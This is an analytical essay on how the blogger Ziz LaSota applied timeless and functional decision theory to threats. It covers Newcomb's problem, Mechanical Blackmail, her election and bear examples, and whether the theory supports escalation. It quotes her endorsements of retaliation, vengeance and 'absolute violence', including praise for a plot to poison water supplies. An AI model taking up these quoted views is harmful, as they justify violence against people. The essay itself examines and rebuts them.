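# Ziz's reading of timeless decision theory as a demand to escalate against threats

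## The decision theory behind refusing threats

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is an account of rational choice that the American writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in 2010. Critics of the blogger Ziz LaSota say she took from it a rule to never surrender to a threat and always escalate. Some press coverage in 2025 described that rule as an ideological cause of the killings that prosecutors connect with her associates, whom outsiders call the Zizians. This account makes separate claims about what the theory implies, what LaSota argued on her blog, and what caused the killings, and any one of them could be right while the others are wrong.

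LaSota studied computer engineering in Alaska and then moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, hoping to work on the risks of advanced AI. She was an avid reader of LessWrong, the main forum of the rationalist community, a loose movement of people who try to reason better using probability theory and psychology. The forum had close ties to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky did his research, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which taught reasoning skills. LaSota attended CFAR events until staff raised concerns and the organisation stopped inviting her. In 2019 she and four others staged a masked protest at the site of a CFAR alumni reunion. Mojave writes in *The Zizians*, an undated warning against the group, that LaSota's blog, Sinceriously, began as a self-improvement column about motivation and habits, became a platform for her ethical and social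 theories, and ended with accusations against CFAR and MIRI.

Mojave also put the charge most briefly: "Zizians do not think it is ever valid to surrender." On this account, surrender is a strategy that invites coercion, whereas fighting bitterly deters it. Mojave was plainly hostile and wrote to keep people away from LaSota. But the document discusses the 2019 protest and none of the later killings, so hindsight about them probably did not shape it. Mojave traced the idea to functional decision theory (FDT), the successor to TDT. The worked example of blackmail comes from FDT.

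### Newcomb's problem

Both theories grew out of a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced to other philosophers in 1969. A predictor who is right 99% of the time offers a player two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only box B or take both. By the time the player chooses, the predictor has gone. She put the million in box B if she predicted that the player would take only that box, and otherwise she left it empty.

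Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act that causes the best expected outcome. Nothing the player does now can change what is in box B. Taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if box B is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty, so a CDT agent takes both. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) showed the force of this argument by supposing that box B has no back, so that a friend standing behind it can already see whether it holds the million.

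But people who reason this way are easy to predict, so they tend to find box B empty. By the figures in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), someone who takes only box B can expect $990,000, from a 99% chance of $1,000,000, while someone who takes both boxes can expect $11,000, from a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000.

Causal theorists reply that the predictor is paying people to be irrational, as an eccentric might pay people to believe the sky is green. Yudkowsky answers that a CDT agent's choice depends on when he makes it. An agent who heard about the game beforehand would bind himself to take only box B, because doing so early would cause the predictor to fill it, yet the same agent takes both boxes if he reaches them unbound. Philosophers remain divided on the problem, with 39% choosing two boxes and 31% choosing one in a 2020 survey of the profession.

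### What an FDT agent chooses

TDT and FDT are meant to give an agent the benefit of binding itself without having to do so in advance. According to the LessWrong Wiki's slogan, a TDT agent decides as if it were determining the output of the abstract computation it carries out. A choice and an accurate prediction of it both reflect the same computation, so an agent that determines the output determines both, and takes one box. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) describes FDT as a successor to TDT and a generalisation of a related proposal by Wei Dai.

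Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between the choice and the prediction subjunctive dependence, which holds between two events when both depend on the same decision procedure. They illustrate it with two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both display 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048. Neither display causes the other, but it would be odd to imagine the sum coming out differently on only one of them. Correlation alone is not enough. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction depends on the choice because the predictor has a working model of the player's reasoning, not because a signal travels back in time. The dependence weakens as her model gets worse.

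The FDT rule then runs as follows. For each available act, suppose that one's decision procedure produces that act in the present situation. Carry the supposition through to everything that depends on the procedure, other people's predictions included. Then take the act for which the resulting world is best on average. Yudkowsky and Soares write this as

$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)=\underset{a\in\mathcal{A}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;\mathbb{E}\big(V\mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x})=a)\big)$$

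*P* stands for the agent's beliefs, *G* for a map of what depends on what, *x* for what the agent has observed, *A* for the set of available acts and *V* for the value of the outcome. The "do" means setting a variable by hand and letting the consequences follow. The underlined expression is a variable in the agent's model of the world that stands for the output of the agent's decision procedure.

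A CDT agent differs from an FDT agent in two ways. When he considers an act, he supposes a change only in the physical act, not in the output of his decision procedure, so the prediction stays fixed. He also starts by ruling out every possible world that conflicts with what he has observed. An FDT agent keeps those worlds in consideration and uses the observation only to identify which of her procedure's outputs she is now choosing. The second difference matters more than the first in the blackmail case.

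Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent chooses a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation, instead of evaluating each act separately. They set it aside because it makes no difference to the dilemmas in their paper, but it makes threats easier to think about. "Pay if a letter comes" and "refuse if a letter comes" are two policies, and a blackmailer who thinks ahead cares which one the victim holds.

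Nobody has a general method for drawing the map *G*, a gap that Yudkowsky and Soares call perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. The map is given in a textbook dilemma, but a person facing a real threat has to guess how far the other side's conduct depends on a prediction of what that person will do. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, a note posted on LessWrong, begins by noting that many rationalists take FDT very seriously and academic decision theorists do not.

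### Mechanical Blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate threats with Mechanical Blackmail, a case from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), by Soares and Fallenstein. A blackmailer holds information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that sends the victim a demand and then publishes the information online unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. She wants the $1,000 but does not want to expose herself, so she first predicts whether the victim would pay on receiving the demand. She is a perfect predictor, and she runs the program only if she foresees payment.

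When the letter arrives, a CDT agent reasons that the program is already running and that he must now choose between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000, so he pays the $1,000. The blackmailer wrote to him because she could predict this. An FDT agent would refuse, and because the blackmailer can predict that too, she never runs the program and the agent loses nothing. A CDT agent who learned of the danger early enough would even pay for a device that bound him to refuse.

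The case for refusing requires the blackmailer's predictions to be nearly perfect. If the blackmailer sometimes mistakes a refuser for a payer, the refuser occasionally receives a letter and loses the full million. The average loss from refusing is then the error rate multiplied by $1,000,000.

| Chance of mistaking a refuser for a payer | Average loss from paying | Average loss from refusing | What an FDT agent does |
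|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $0 | Refuses |
| 0.09% | $1,000 | $900 | Refuses |
| 0.11% | $1,000 | $1,100 | Pays |
| 1% | $1,000 | $10,000 | Pays |

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the first three cases. They print the third error rate as 0.011%, which must be a slip, since at that rate refusing would cost only $110 on average and an FDT agent would still refuse. In the fourth row, the blackmailer is as accurate as Newcomb's predictor, right 99% of the time, and an FDT agent pays.

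With the sums of money in Newcomb's problem, taking one box is the better policy as soon as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. In Mechanical Blackmail, refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer recognises refusers more than 99.9% of the time. The error rate has to be below the demand divided by the damage, so the worse the threatened harm, the surer one has to be that the blackmailer can tell a refuser from a payer. If the program would do $10,000,000 of damage and the demand stayed at $1,000, an error rate above 0.01% would be enough to make an FDT agent pay. These calculations therefore don't support a rule of refusing however great the threatened harm.

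### The conditions for refusal

The case for refusal depends entirely on the blackmailer accurately predicting the victim's response before making the threat. If she sends the same letter to every house in town without predicting how anyone will respond, a householder who refuses to pay loses $1,000,000 to save $1,000.

The blackmailer also has to hold back when she expects a refusal. If she foresaw one and went ahead anyway, perhaps out of spite or to frighten her next victim, the refuser would be no better protected than anyone else. And she has to lose by carrying out the threat, because this gives her a reason to hold back. If publication did her no harm, she could threaten even a victim who would very probably refuse.

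The victim also has to know all this. Yudkowsky and Soares claim an advantage for FDT only in what they call fair problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that dilemma.

The example recommends refusing to give the threatener what she demands. It does not mention retaliation, which means harming the threatener in return even though doing so also harms oneself. The victim can only wire the money or not wire it. The $1,000,000 that the blackmailer stands to lose comes from her own program and her own secret, not from anything the victim does. In the reasoning that Mojave attributes to the Zizians, the victim creates the deterrent by fighting and has to bear the resulting harm. Because this mechanism is different, it needs a separate argument.

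### Refusing after the threat has arrived

An FDT agent refuses to pay even after she receives the blackmail letter, when the program is already running and paying $1,000 within 24 hours would save her $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares base this refusal on general reasoning rather than a special rule about threats, and they apply the same reasoning to a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In that case, a driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift in return for $1,000 on arrival in the city. The driver cannot enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. A CDT agent knows that once he reached the city he would see nothing to gain by paying, so he cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves him behind. An FDT agent pays when she reaches the city, though she is already safe and nobody can force her to. In both cases, the FDT agent acts as she would have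 bound herself to act beforehand.

So with the letter in hand, she compares a world in which her procedure is to pay, where she almost certainly gets such a letter, with one in which it is to refuse, where she almost certainly does not. She makes this comparison instead of weighing a loss of $1,000 against a loss of $1,000,000.

If the predictor is perfect, only agents who would pay ever receive the letter. If it is fallible, some refusers receive it too. At an error rate of 0.09%, nine in every ten thousand refusers get the letter, refuse, and lose $1,000,000, knowing that the blackmailer has misjudged them. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this because, they argue, it is "advantageous to be *the kind* of agent that makes such decisions".

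Many readers resist this conclusion. In the LessWrong discussion *quantum suicide decision theory and the multiverse*, one commenter addressed the objection that a person lives only in this world, so if an act will kill them in this world, that is always reason enough not to do it. The commenter replied by considering an earlier choice, made by someone who foresees that Mechanical Blackmail might happen and is deciding how to respond if it does. That person can still benefit from being a refuser. Someone who already has the letter and knows that the blackmailer has erred can no longer get that benefit and can only lose by refusing.

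LaSota's own reasoning about threats starts after the threat has arrived. She called acting in this position "collapsing a timeline", which meant doing what would have kept the situation from arising if the other side had correctly predicted she would do it.

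## What Ziz wrote about threats, surrender and vengeance

LaSota explained this idea in *Narrative Breadcrumbs vs Grizzly Bear*, a post on the blog Sinceriously. The blog is offline, and the surviving copy has no dates on the post or its comments. The post is probably an early one, because LaSota introduced it as groundwork for a form of "fusion", and a former associate calls the blog's first posts the Fusion sequence. The associate, who met LaSota in 2016, recalls in *(Re)introduction of a rationalist dragon, and clarifications on Ziz’s character* that they discussed the ideas behind those first posts, which dealt with internal cohesion and self-trust.

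### Doubts in 2016

LaSota recalled in *Net Negative*, a later memoir of a CFAR workshop on AI safety strategy, that in 2016 she doubted TDT had any applications between human beings. At the workshop she asked Anna Salamon, who helped run CFAR, whether her own efforts to save the world would do more harm than good. Salamon said they would. LaSota offered to leave the movement permanently if two thirds of a panel of judges agreed.

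She also considered suicide, but thought that despite her doubts she might be "timelessly obligated" to rule it out, because judges who foresaw it might spare her out of pity and get the verdict wrong. So in this early application of the theory, she was making it easier for other people to decide against her.

Salamon later asked what LaSota would do if Salamon tried to push her out of the community anyway. LaSota replied that she would retaliate socially, probably with a LessWrong post claiming that Salamon thought LaSota was bad for the world because she was trans. LaSota recalled reasoning that if the right thing to do was always to surrender, "the right thing would always lose. Deterrence was necessary."

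Of LaSota's remarks about surrender, this comes closest to the doctrine Mojave attributed to her. But she claimed only that one should not always surrender, which is much weaker than claiming that one never should. The retaliation she had in mind was a blog post, and in the same week she was ready to give up her friends and her life's work on other people's say-so.

The two also disagreed about what TDT requires of people. Salamon argued that applying it at an intuitive level included letting others adjust one's values somewhat. LaSota asked what Salamon would do on a planet where everyone else valued something alien and meant to wipe out sentient beings to get more of it. By LaSota's account, Salamon said she would come to value the alien thing a little in return for others coming to value what she valued, a trade LaSota did not want to make.

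### The election

LaSota began the grizzly bear post with a conversation about voting. The other person was convinced that one presidential candidate was much more likely than the other to start a nuclear war, and that this mattered more than anything else about the election. LaSota asked them to imagine casting the deciding vote. In this scenario, the safer candidate knows this, hires spies to watch the voter, and concludes that the voter would never support the riskier candidate. The safer candidate therefore helps the riskier one win the other party's primary, leaving the voter only one acceptable choice.

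In this scenario, the chance of nuclear war is 10% if the riskier candidate becomes president and 1% if anyone else does. Voting for the riskier candidate guarantees that candidate's victory, while voting for the safer one leaves the riskier candidate a 25% chance of winning. LaSota put the risk of war at 10% if the voter refuses to give in to the manipulation, 2.5% if the voter gives in, and 1% if the manipulation had never happened. The 2.5% figure is slightly too low because she multiplied 25% by 10% but left out the 1% risk in the other 75% of cases. Including it brings the total to 3.25%.

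LaSota said she would vote for the riskier candidate because the manipulation was "game-theoretic blackmail". The other person asked how she could consider avoiding blackmail more important than averting nuclear war. By election night the primary is over, and refusing to give in to the blackmail roughly triples the risk of nuclear war.

Her answer depends on comparing policies. Suppose the safer candidate predicts the voter correctly with probability *p*, whichever policy the voter holds, and interferes in the primary only after predicting that the voter will yield. Refusing is then the better policy if

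$$p(1\%)+(1-p)(10\%)\;<\;p(3.25\%)+(1-p)(1\%)$$

which holds when *p* is greater than 80%.

| Accuracy of the prediction | Risk of war if the voter's policy is to refuse | Risk of war if the voter's policy is to yield |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| 90% | 1.9% | 3.0% |
| 80% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 70% | 3.7% | 2.6% |

With LaSota's own figure of 2.5%, the threshold would be about 86%. Either number is far below the 99.9% required in Mechanical Blackmail, where refusing could cost a thousand times as much as paying. Here, refusing after the manipulation adds only four times as much to the risk of war as yielding does (9 percentage points compared with 2.25).

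Even 80% accuracy is demanding, though, because the campaign has to recognize the rare voter who would refuse. Almost any voter who feared a nuclear war would yield, so a campaign that predicted yielding every time would nearly always be right, but that accuracy would not protect a refuser. LaSota did not calculate a threshold, and she called her assumptions about elections unrealistic.

Ziz made her refusal conditional on its working. She wrote that someone who believed integrity could not have kept the safer candidate from interfering would put integrity aside and vote to lower the risk. To refuse in the face of Armageddon, she wrote, "You must actually believe integrity collapses timelines". This conflicts with the description of her view as refusal for its own sake.

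Most of the post is about how to hold that belief firmly enough to act on it. LaSota argued that someone who resists blackmail only to feel principled will give in when the stakes are high enough. Such a person is following "narrative breadcrumbs", the small rewards people get from living up to a flattering story about themselves. LaSota compared them to someone who leaves a trail of breadcrumbs when a bear charges, whereas a person with a gun will shoot the bear because they believe bullets work.

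She thought people could trust abstract reasoning in the same way, even without a gut feeling for it. In another of her examples, a bear is charging at someone in a car with no doors or roof. The key is in one of a hundred numbered boxes, and a note gives the number as 13 times 5. Nobody would need willpower to open box 65 first.

Refusing a threat works only if the other side predicts well and cares about the prediction, whereas 13 times 5 is 65 whatever the bear does. A person who trusted refusal as firmly as multiplication might stop checking whether those conditions held.

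### The emperor's bear

LaSota ended the post with a test. In it, an evil emperor enjoys watching his pet bear hunt people. She named him after Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for his work on facial expressions. A captive has a 25% chance of escaping by dodging around trees until the bear tires. Captives who stand still spoil the bear's training, so the emperor would rather let them go.

The captive shouts that he will stand still and bare his throat. The emperor, who reads faces with 99% accuracy, looks through his spyglass and says he doesn't believe it. He adds that he would have let the captive go if it had been true, and has the cage opened. LaSota then asks the reader what to do.

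Running now gives a 25% chance of survival, and standing still presumably gives none. As a policy, though, standing still is better. The emperor recognises and releases 99% of the people who would stand still, so 99% of them survive. He also recognises 99% of the people who would run, and a quarter of those escape the bear. He releases the other 1% by mistake, so 25.75% of the people who would run survive. The two policies give the same chance of survival when the emperor is right about 57% of the time.

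Under LaSota's theory, the captive should therefore stand still while the bear charges. Standing still collapses the timeline, because the emperor would have kept the bear in its cage if he had predicted the captive's choice correctly. He misjudges a few of the people who would stand still, and they die, but the same policy saves the others.

This looks like complete surrender to anyone watching. The captive does not fight, run or threaten anyone. He offers his throat because the emperor's plan depends on a chase. The idea does not by itself favour fighting, since the act that collapses the timeline is submission in the forest and defiance in the election.

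### Retaliation and self-defence in 2019

LaSota's writing in 2019 was more violent. *LaSota's Attitudes Toward Violence* (2025), a wiki page largely copied from a Medium article, collects passages from that year onwards. According to its header, an AI wrote most of the text and readers should double-check its sources. The exact wording of these passages is therefore less certain than that of the two posts above, and some appear with little context.

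At the end of "Punching Evil", a blog post written before the 2019 protest, LaSota described a government and its laws as a Schelling point for peace, an arrangement people can settle on because each expects the others to settle on it too. She wrote that maliciously suing someone for saying something true would break that peace. If a "vampire", her word for a predatory person, used the state this way to escalate to physical violence, "there would be no moral obligation not to perform self defense." She added that vampires tend to flee at the first sign of resistance.

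According to Salamon, LaSota made similar remarks on Discord shortly before the protest, after someone suggested that MIRI could sue her for libel. LaSota wrote that if MIRI tried to silence her with governmental force, that would be physical violence, and that her side was prepared to defend itself if MIRI escalated to that. She didn't answer when someone asked whether self-defence meant going to court. The remarks unnerved Salamon and some of her colleagues, partly because CFAR had banned LaSota from the reunion and she might have seen enforcement of that ban as governmental force.

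Taken literally, these statements allow force only in response to force. But LaSota counted a lawsuit as force, so she could have used physical force first and still considered it self-defence. Her argument relies on this broad definition and does not use timeless decision theory.

On November 13, 2019, LaSota described an argument with her associate Gwen Danielson, who she thought was asserting ownership of her. She had told Danielson "I would not at any point back down" if Danielson claimed a right to attack her and treated fighting back as new aggression. They might never agree on when they were even, and if that led to a runaway loop of revenge, "so be it". In that case, she thought, they might as well try to kill each other on the spot. Worried that Danielson might get up faster, LaSota stood up and waited in silence. The extract ends there and describes no fight.

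Here LaSota did accept unlimited escalation, as something she would put up with rather than give in. She presented it as the result of two people each insisting that the other had started it. She did not recommend answering every injury with a greater one.

In a separate post about sexual assault, published the same day, LaSota connected retaliation directly to the theory: "A part of me said to retaliate for timeless reasons." The man was stronger, but she thought she could injure him badly in a surprise attack, and could probably kill him and evade the law. The extract describes an impulse, not an attack, but it shows that by 2019 she could see killing someone as an application of the theory she had doubted three years earlier.

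### Vengeance as the typical case

After LaSota made her accusations against MIRI and CFAR public, she discussed the grizzly bear post in its comments. She did not withdraw the answer, but she regretted choosing a test in which "the TDT behavior is object-level submissive", because she thought other rationalists already had a blind spot there.

LaSota wrote that Salamon's version of TDT was "strictly about preserving timelines (via submission)". Taking one box in Newcomb's problem fits this because the player does what the predictor hoped for and so ends up in the world where the box is full. LaSota thought her own version was unusual because it also covered collapsing timelines.

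She alleged that MIRI had failed at this by paying a blackmailer, a former employee who knew the theory and the people well. Others in the rationalist community dispute that. According to their secondhand account, MIRI and the former employee settled a legal dispute and agreed not to discuss it, and he ended up with no more money than he started with.

LaSota imagined that MIRI's staff had expected to announce their refusal and watch the blackmailer give up, impressed by their cleverness. Instead, she claimed, he stepped up a campaign of minor harassment until they accepted that he couldn't be reasoned with. She concluded that people have to keep refusing even when refusal has visibly failed. But a blackmailer who carries on regardless may not be responding to predictions at all, and the theory gives no reason to refuse someone like that. LaSota treated his persistence as a bluff, though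 it could also have been evidence that her argument didn't apply to him.

The same comment ends: "I think vengeance is basically the natural prototypical instance of using TDT." The connection is easy to reconstruct. Vengeance requires some sacrifice from the avenger and cannot undo the harm, so a CDT agent would take revenge only to prevent further harm. But an attacker who can predict who will take revenge may choose not to attack those people. LaSota gave worked examples for the election and the bear but not for vengeance, and she did not ask how accurate the attacker's prediction would need to be.

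She seems to have had motives besides deterrence. A later comment in the thread, unsigned in the copy but apparently hers, adds that she would care about justice even if everyone were going to die anyway. In the original post, she had insisted that integrity was not a goal in itself.

She took the idea of defying the evidence further in comments under *Net Negative*. She wrote that people who don't want others to control them through self-fulfilling prophecies sometimes have to act as if they were playing chicken "against a universe", with no visible driver in the other car. She criticised MIRI and CFAR for improvising under pressure instead of working out "what moral lines they'd never yield" and would die to defend.

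Her own example was her decision to publish her accusations. She believed that Salamon could have gotten rid of her, and might have done so if Salamon had foreseen the accusations. LaSota decided to publish anyway, reasoning that if fear of removal silenced everyone in her position, the threat would always work. In another comment she wrote, "If you would do evil in the depths of hell, you are evil," and claimed that she would do the right thing even if she had to suffer eternally for it.

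This rule applies no matter how much a person loses by following it, which goes beyond anything in the grizzly bear post. But it is a rule against doing wrong, so paying a blackmailer would break it only if paying were wrong, which the decision theory was supposed to determine.

By June 2020, according to the wiki, LaSota was defending vengeance on a very large scale. She wrote that the world would be better if Nakam had succeeded. Nakam was a group that tried to poison German water supplies in revenge for the Holocaust, and LaSota argued that almost the entire adult population of Germany had been complicit. When someone objected that vengeance leads to endless cycles of destruction, she asked what they had read about it, and they answered *Romeo and Juliet*. She wrote that, from what she had heard, cycles of vengeance "tended to be iteratively de-escalating".

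LaSota defended revenge partly on the ground that it dies down, but she offered no cases to support this. The claim is hard to reconcile with a rule of always escalating, since a cycle in which both sides followed that rule would grow with every round.

The statements that the wiki dates to 2022 show no such restraint. In July she wrote that "the only correct answer is absolute violence", though the extract doesn't include what she was answering. She said she was at war with anyone who cooperated, even indirectly, with people she regarded as a mob. In her last recorded post, on July 27, she said she hated having held a nonviolent protest. None of these extracts mentions prediction, timelines or decision theory.

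### Where "never surrender" comes from

Mojave wrote on the website zizians.info that Zizians never think it valid to surrender. Mojave quoted LaSota on other subjects but not on this one. The only words Mojave presented as the group's own here are the phrases "nosell" and "collapse the timeline". In wrestling slang, to no-sell a blow is to act as though it had no effect.

Mojave must have written the document after the protest in 2019. In a comment under *Net Negative*, LaSota complained that "some smear site" had wrongly called her a follower of the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham a year before. She almost certainly meant Mojave's site, because Mojave had attributed Bentham's ethics to the Zizians. The wiki dates her last known statement online to July 2022, so the document was probably online by the middle of 2021. Her comment did not mention surrender, but this is only weak evidence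 that the summary was fair, because she was not going through the document claim by claim.

Mojave may also have heard things that LaSota never published, and what LaSota did publish supports part of the summary. She said that deterrence was necessary, that she would not back down from Danielson, and that people should have moral lines they would die to defend. Each of these statements is narrower than a ban on all surrender, and the emperor's bear is a direct counterexample to such a ban, at least in outward behaviour.

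Her words give less support to the idea of escalating to the maximum. Mojave wrote of fighting bitterly enough to make coercion not worthwhile, which does not require each response to be harsher than the attack. LaSota accepted a runaway feud in one quarrel in 2019 and called for "absolute violence" in 2022, but in the surviving extracts she did not derive either from timeless decision theory. When she did invoke the theory in favour of violence, she was discussing retaliation and vengeance, and she never said that the response had to exceed the original harm.

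## Whether the theory supports escalation

Other writers state the doctrine more strongly than LaSota did. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Brennan says the Zizians believed an obscure version of decision theory on which "you should always escalate when threatened". Beam gives a milder version in the New York Times article *She Wanted to Save the World From A.I. Then She Started Killing* (2025), that one should never back down from a confrontation. Both were describing what people believed, which is a separate question from whether TDT or FDT gives anyone a good reason to believe it. On that second question, LaSota's case is stronger than her critics usually allow.

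### The case for retaliation

Retaliation often does the retaliator no good. Once enemy missiles have destroyed a country's cities, firing back saves nobody. But an attacker has a reason to hold back only if he expects the victim to fire anyway. So a disposition to retaliate can deter only if it persists when retaliating no longer helps. An FDT agent retaliates if that is the better policy, without needing a doomsday machine to make her do it.

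Parfit described a related case in which a robber breaks into a man's house and threatens his family to make him open the safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so when the robber tortures him, the man begs him to continue. Threats are now useless, so the robber can only flee. Parfit thought it rational to take the drug, even though the man behaves irrationally afterward. An FDT agent would try to get the same protection without the drug.

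FDT's supporters also accept LaSota's answer to the emperor's bear. On LessWrong, a commenter objected that the bear is already loose, so standing still can't prevent anything. FDT's defenders replied that running amounts to choosing to have a bear released on you. One of them found it odd that a captive could know the emperor was 99% accurate, but given that knowledge, they agreed with LaSota. Her critics therefore have to show that she went wrong in a later step of her reasoning.

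### From refusing to fighting back

If someone refuses a demand, the threatener doesn't get what she wanted, and if she then gives up, the refuser has lost nothing. Yudkowsky has compared this kind of refusal to being a rock. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"*, a LessWrong post from 2025, quotes his argument that a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock, unless someone is willing to accept a loss to punish particular ways of making decisions. His example in the post adds a third option to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Either player can also press Nuke, which leaves each of them with −100. A player who can read the other's source code might threaten to press Nuke unless the other cooperates and lets himself be exploited. Nobody would try this on a rock, because a rock cannot give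 in. Yudkowsky concludes that an agent benefits from being able to respond to offers of trade but not from being able to respond to threats.

A rock doesn't hit back, though. The argument supports ignoring a threat, and it gives no reason to pursue the threatener afterwards. Retaliation is a further act with a cost of its own. Suppose an attack costs the victim *h*, retaliating costs a further *r*, and a known policy of retaliation lowers the chance of attack from *p* to *q*. Counting only the victim's losses, the policy is worthwhile if

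$$q(h+r)<ph$$

If retaliating does a person as much harm as the original attack, a policy of retaliating has to prevent more than half of all attacks to leave them better off. If retaliating does 99 times as much harm, as it might for someone who risks death or life in prison, the policy has to prevent more than 99% of attacks.

LaSota has a good reply, which is that some aggressors never make a demand. A victim can't refuse an assault the way one can refuse a blackmailer, and so could deter it only by resisting or retaliating. LaSota invoked "timeless reasons" in such a case. This argument supports some retaliation, but only enough to make the attack not worth attempting.

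Yudkowsky's fiction contains a rule of this limited kind. In *planecrash*, an online story that he began after LaSota had written most of her posts on the theory, children learn how to divide 12 sweets. One child proposes a split, and if the other rejects it, neither gets anything. A child who is offered 5, when 6 would be fair, should accept with a probability slightly below 6/7. The proposer then gets slightly less than 6 on average and would have done better by making a fair offer. The children also learn not to try to wipe out the other player's entire gain, because the unfair offer could have been an honest mistake.

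The same method works for threats. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. If they crash, each loses 100. If one swerves, he loses 1 and the other gains 5. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would be fair and worth 2 to each on average. Now suppose one driver commits to going straight.

| How often the victim yields | Threatener's average result | Victim's average result |
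|---|---|---|
| Always | 5 | −1 |
| 98% of the time | 2.9 | −2.98 |
| 97% of the time | 1.85 | −3.97 |
| Half the time | −47.5 | −50.5 |
| Never | −100 | −100 |

If the victim yields 97% of the time, the threat is no longer worth making, because the threatener gets 1.85 on average, less than the 2 he would have got from the coin. Never yielding deters a calculating threatener no better than this. If the threatener goes ahead regardless, a victim who never yields loses 100, compared with an average of 3.97 for one who yields 97% of the time.

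This calculation requires the victim to know what the threatener stands to gain and the threatener to know the victim's policy. Under the same approach, a victim who knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs should simply refuse, which is closer to LaSota's position. *planecrash* also contains a harsher example, in which the people of its fictional world would let aliens destroy the universe rather than pay $5 to prevent it. One LessWrong commenter warned readers not to confuse *planecrash*'s rule against giving in to threats with FDT, and said the story never fully explains the rule.

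### Police, courts and landlords

Police and courts mostly apply general rules. An officer with a warrant usually hasn't asked how the particular suspect reasons and will make the arrest either way, so there is little subjunctive dependence between the suspect's choice and the officer's. In a reply to the 2026 post *Iran and FDT*, the commenter who separated FDT from *planecrash* complained of people who think FDT rules out ever giving in. The commenter said the advice holds only against "sufficiently good simulators whose behavior depends on their simulation of you", and that this condition is almost never met.

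Many of the unpleasant things that institutions do are also not threats in the relevant sense. A landlord who evicts a tenant for not paying may simply want the rent from someone else. In that case he would evict whether or not the prospect of eviction changed the tenant's behaviour, so a reputation for ignoring eviction notices gives the tenant no protection. The same applies to a bank that repossesses a house. Yielding to such actions does not encourage more of them, because they do not depend on how the target is expected to respond.

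The law does, however, depend somewhat on how people make decisions, because legislators set penalties partly in the expectation that people will respond to them. If everyone who reasoned in a certain way refused to comply, the penalties might stop being worth imposing. Supporters of this idea compare it to ransomware, where attackers would lose their income if all victims refused to pay, even though each victim may do better by paying. On this view, the penalties depend on the decisions of everyone who reasons similarly, rather than on a prediction of what one person will do.

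That could matter in a large population whose members knew how the others reasoned, but a handful of people with an unusual theory can't change police procedure this way. Courts also imprison people to keep them from hurting others, so they have a reason to lock up someone whom no penalty would deter.

### Fighting a stronger opponent

To deter an opponent, a retaliator must be able to do more harm than the opponent would gain by going ahead. A small group fighting a police force usually can't. Open resistance also gives the state more to gain from winning, since others are watching, so escalation can strengthen its motive to go ahead.

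*Iran and FDT* makes a related argument about Iran, which it treats as the closest real example of a state that never gives in. It blames this stance for decades of sanctions and bombing, a ruined economy and the emigration of many of the country's most capable people. The United States is not a single calculating opponent, because each new administration may persuade itself that Iran will give in. Iran's past refusals therefore lose some of their deterrent value every four to eight years. Iran's opponents also have interests of their own in its nuclear programme and its regional allies, so a compromise could leave both sides better off than holding out.

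Iran is only one case, and nobody can check how it would have fared if it had been more accommodating. The post also grants that Iran's stubbornness comes from domestic politics, not from anyone applying FDT. But if a state with an army can't reliably deter a stronger opponent by refusing to concede, a few people with guns are much less likely to succeed.

The weaker side can deter an attack without being able to win, as long as fighting would hurt the attacker more than the prize is worth. A mugger may leave alone someone who is known to fight back, and threatening even a small chance of serious injury can deter a bully who has little at stake. Unpredictability can also deter. One LessWrong commenter argued that Russia had delayed Western missile strikes on its territory for two years by threatening to escalate, because NATO could not predict what the Kremlin would do. But Russia has nuclear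 weapons, and this kind of deterrence works because the other side predicts badly, whereas TDT's case for refusal depends on the other side predicting well.

### Threats, deterrence and commitment races

In this literature, a threat is a commitment to do something that harms one's own interests and that one would do only to influence someone else. A vow to retaliate whatever the consequences fits that definition. If LaSota made such a vow, an opponent who had learned from her never to give in to threats would ignore it, and she would then have to carry it out.

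In Chicken, two drivers who both follow the rule of never yielding get −100 each. If each expects the other to yield to whoever commits first, both have a reason to commit before they know enough to tell whether the commitment is wise. Researchers call this a commitment race. Much of the work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflicts that might involve AI systems, starts from this problem.

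Judging policies instead of acts doesn't by itself end the race, because both sides can do it. A target can adopt a policy of ignoring threats to make threatening pointless, while a threatener can adopt a policy of carrying them out regardless to make resisting pointless. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* raises this objection to Yudkowsky's rock, describing a player who nukes the occasional rock to convince his other victims that surrender is their best option. Yudkowsky had made an exception for agents who accept losses to punish certain ways of deciding, but LaSota's policy makes her that kind of agent in her opponents' eyes. Her quarrel with Danielson in 2019 had the same form, since each might have treated the other's defence as new aggression.

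One reply is that potential targets can band together against threateners, which may make a world without threats more likely. Another is that two people who disagree about what is fair can yield to each other most of the time, as in the 97% policy, and so avoid most of the damage. This works because neither of them always escalates.

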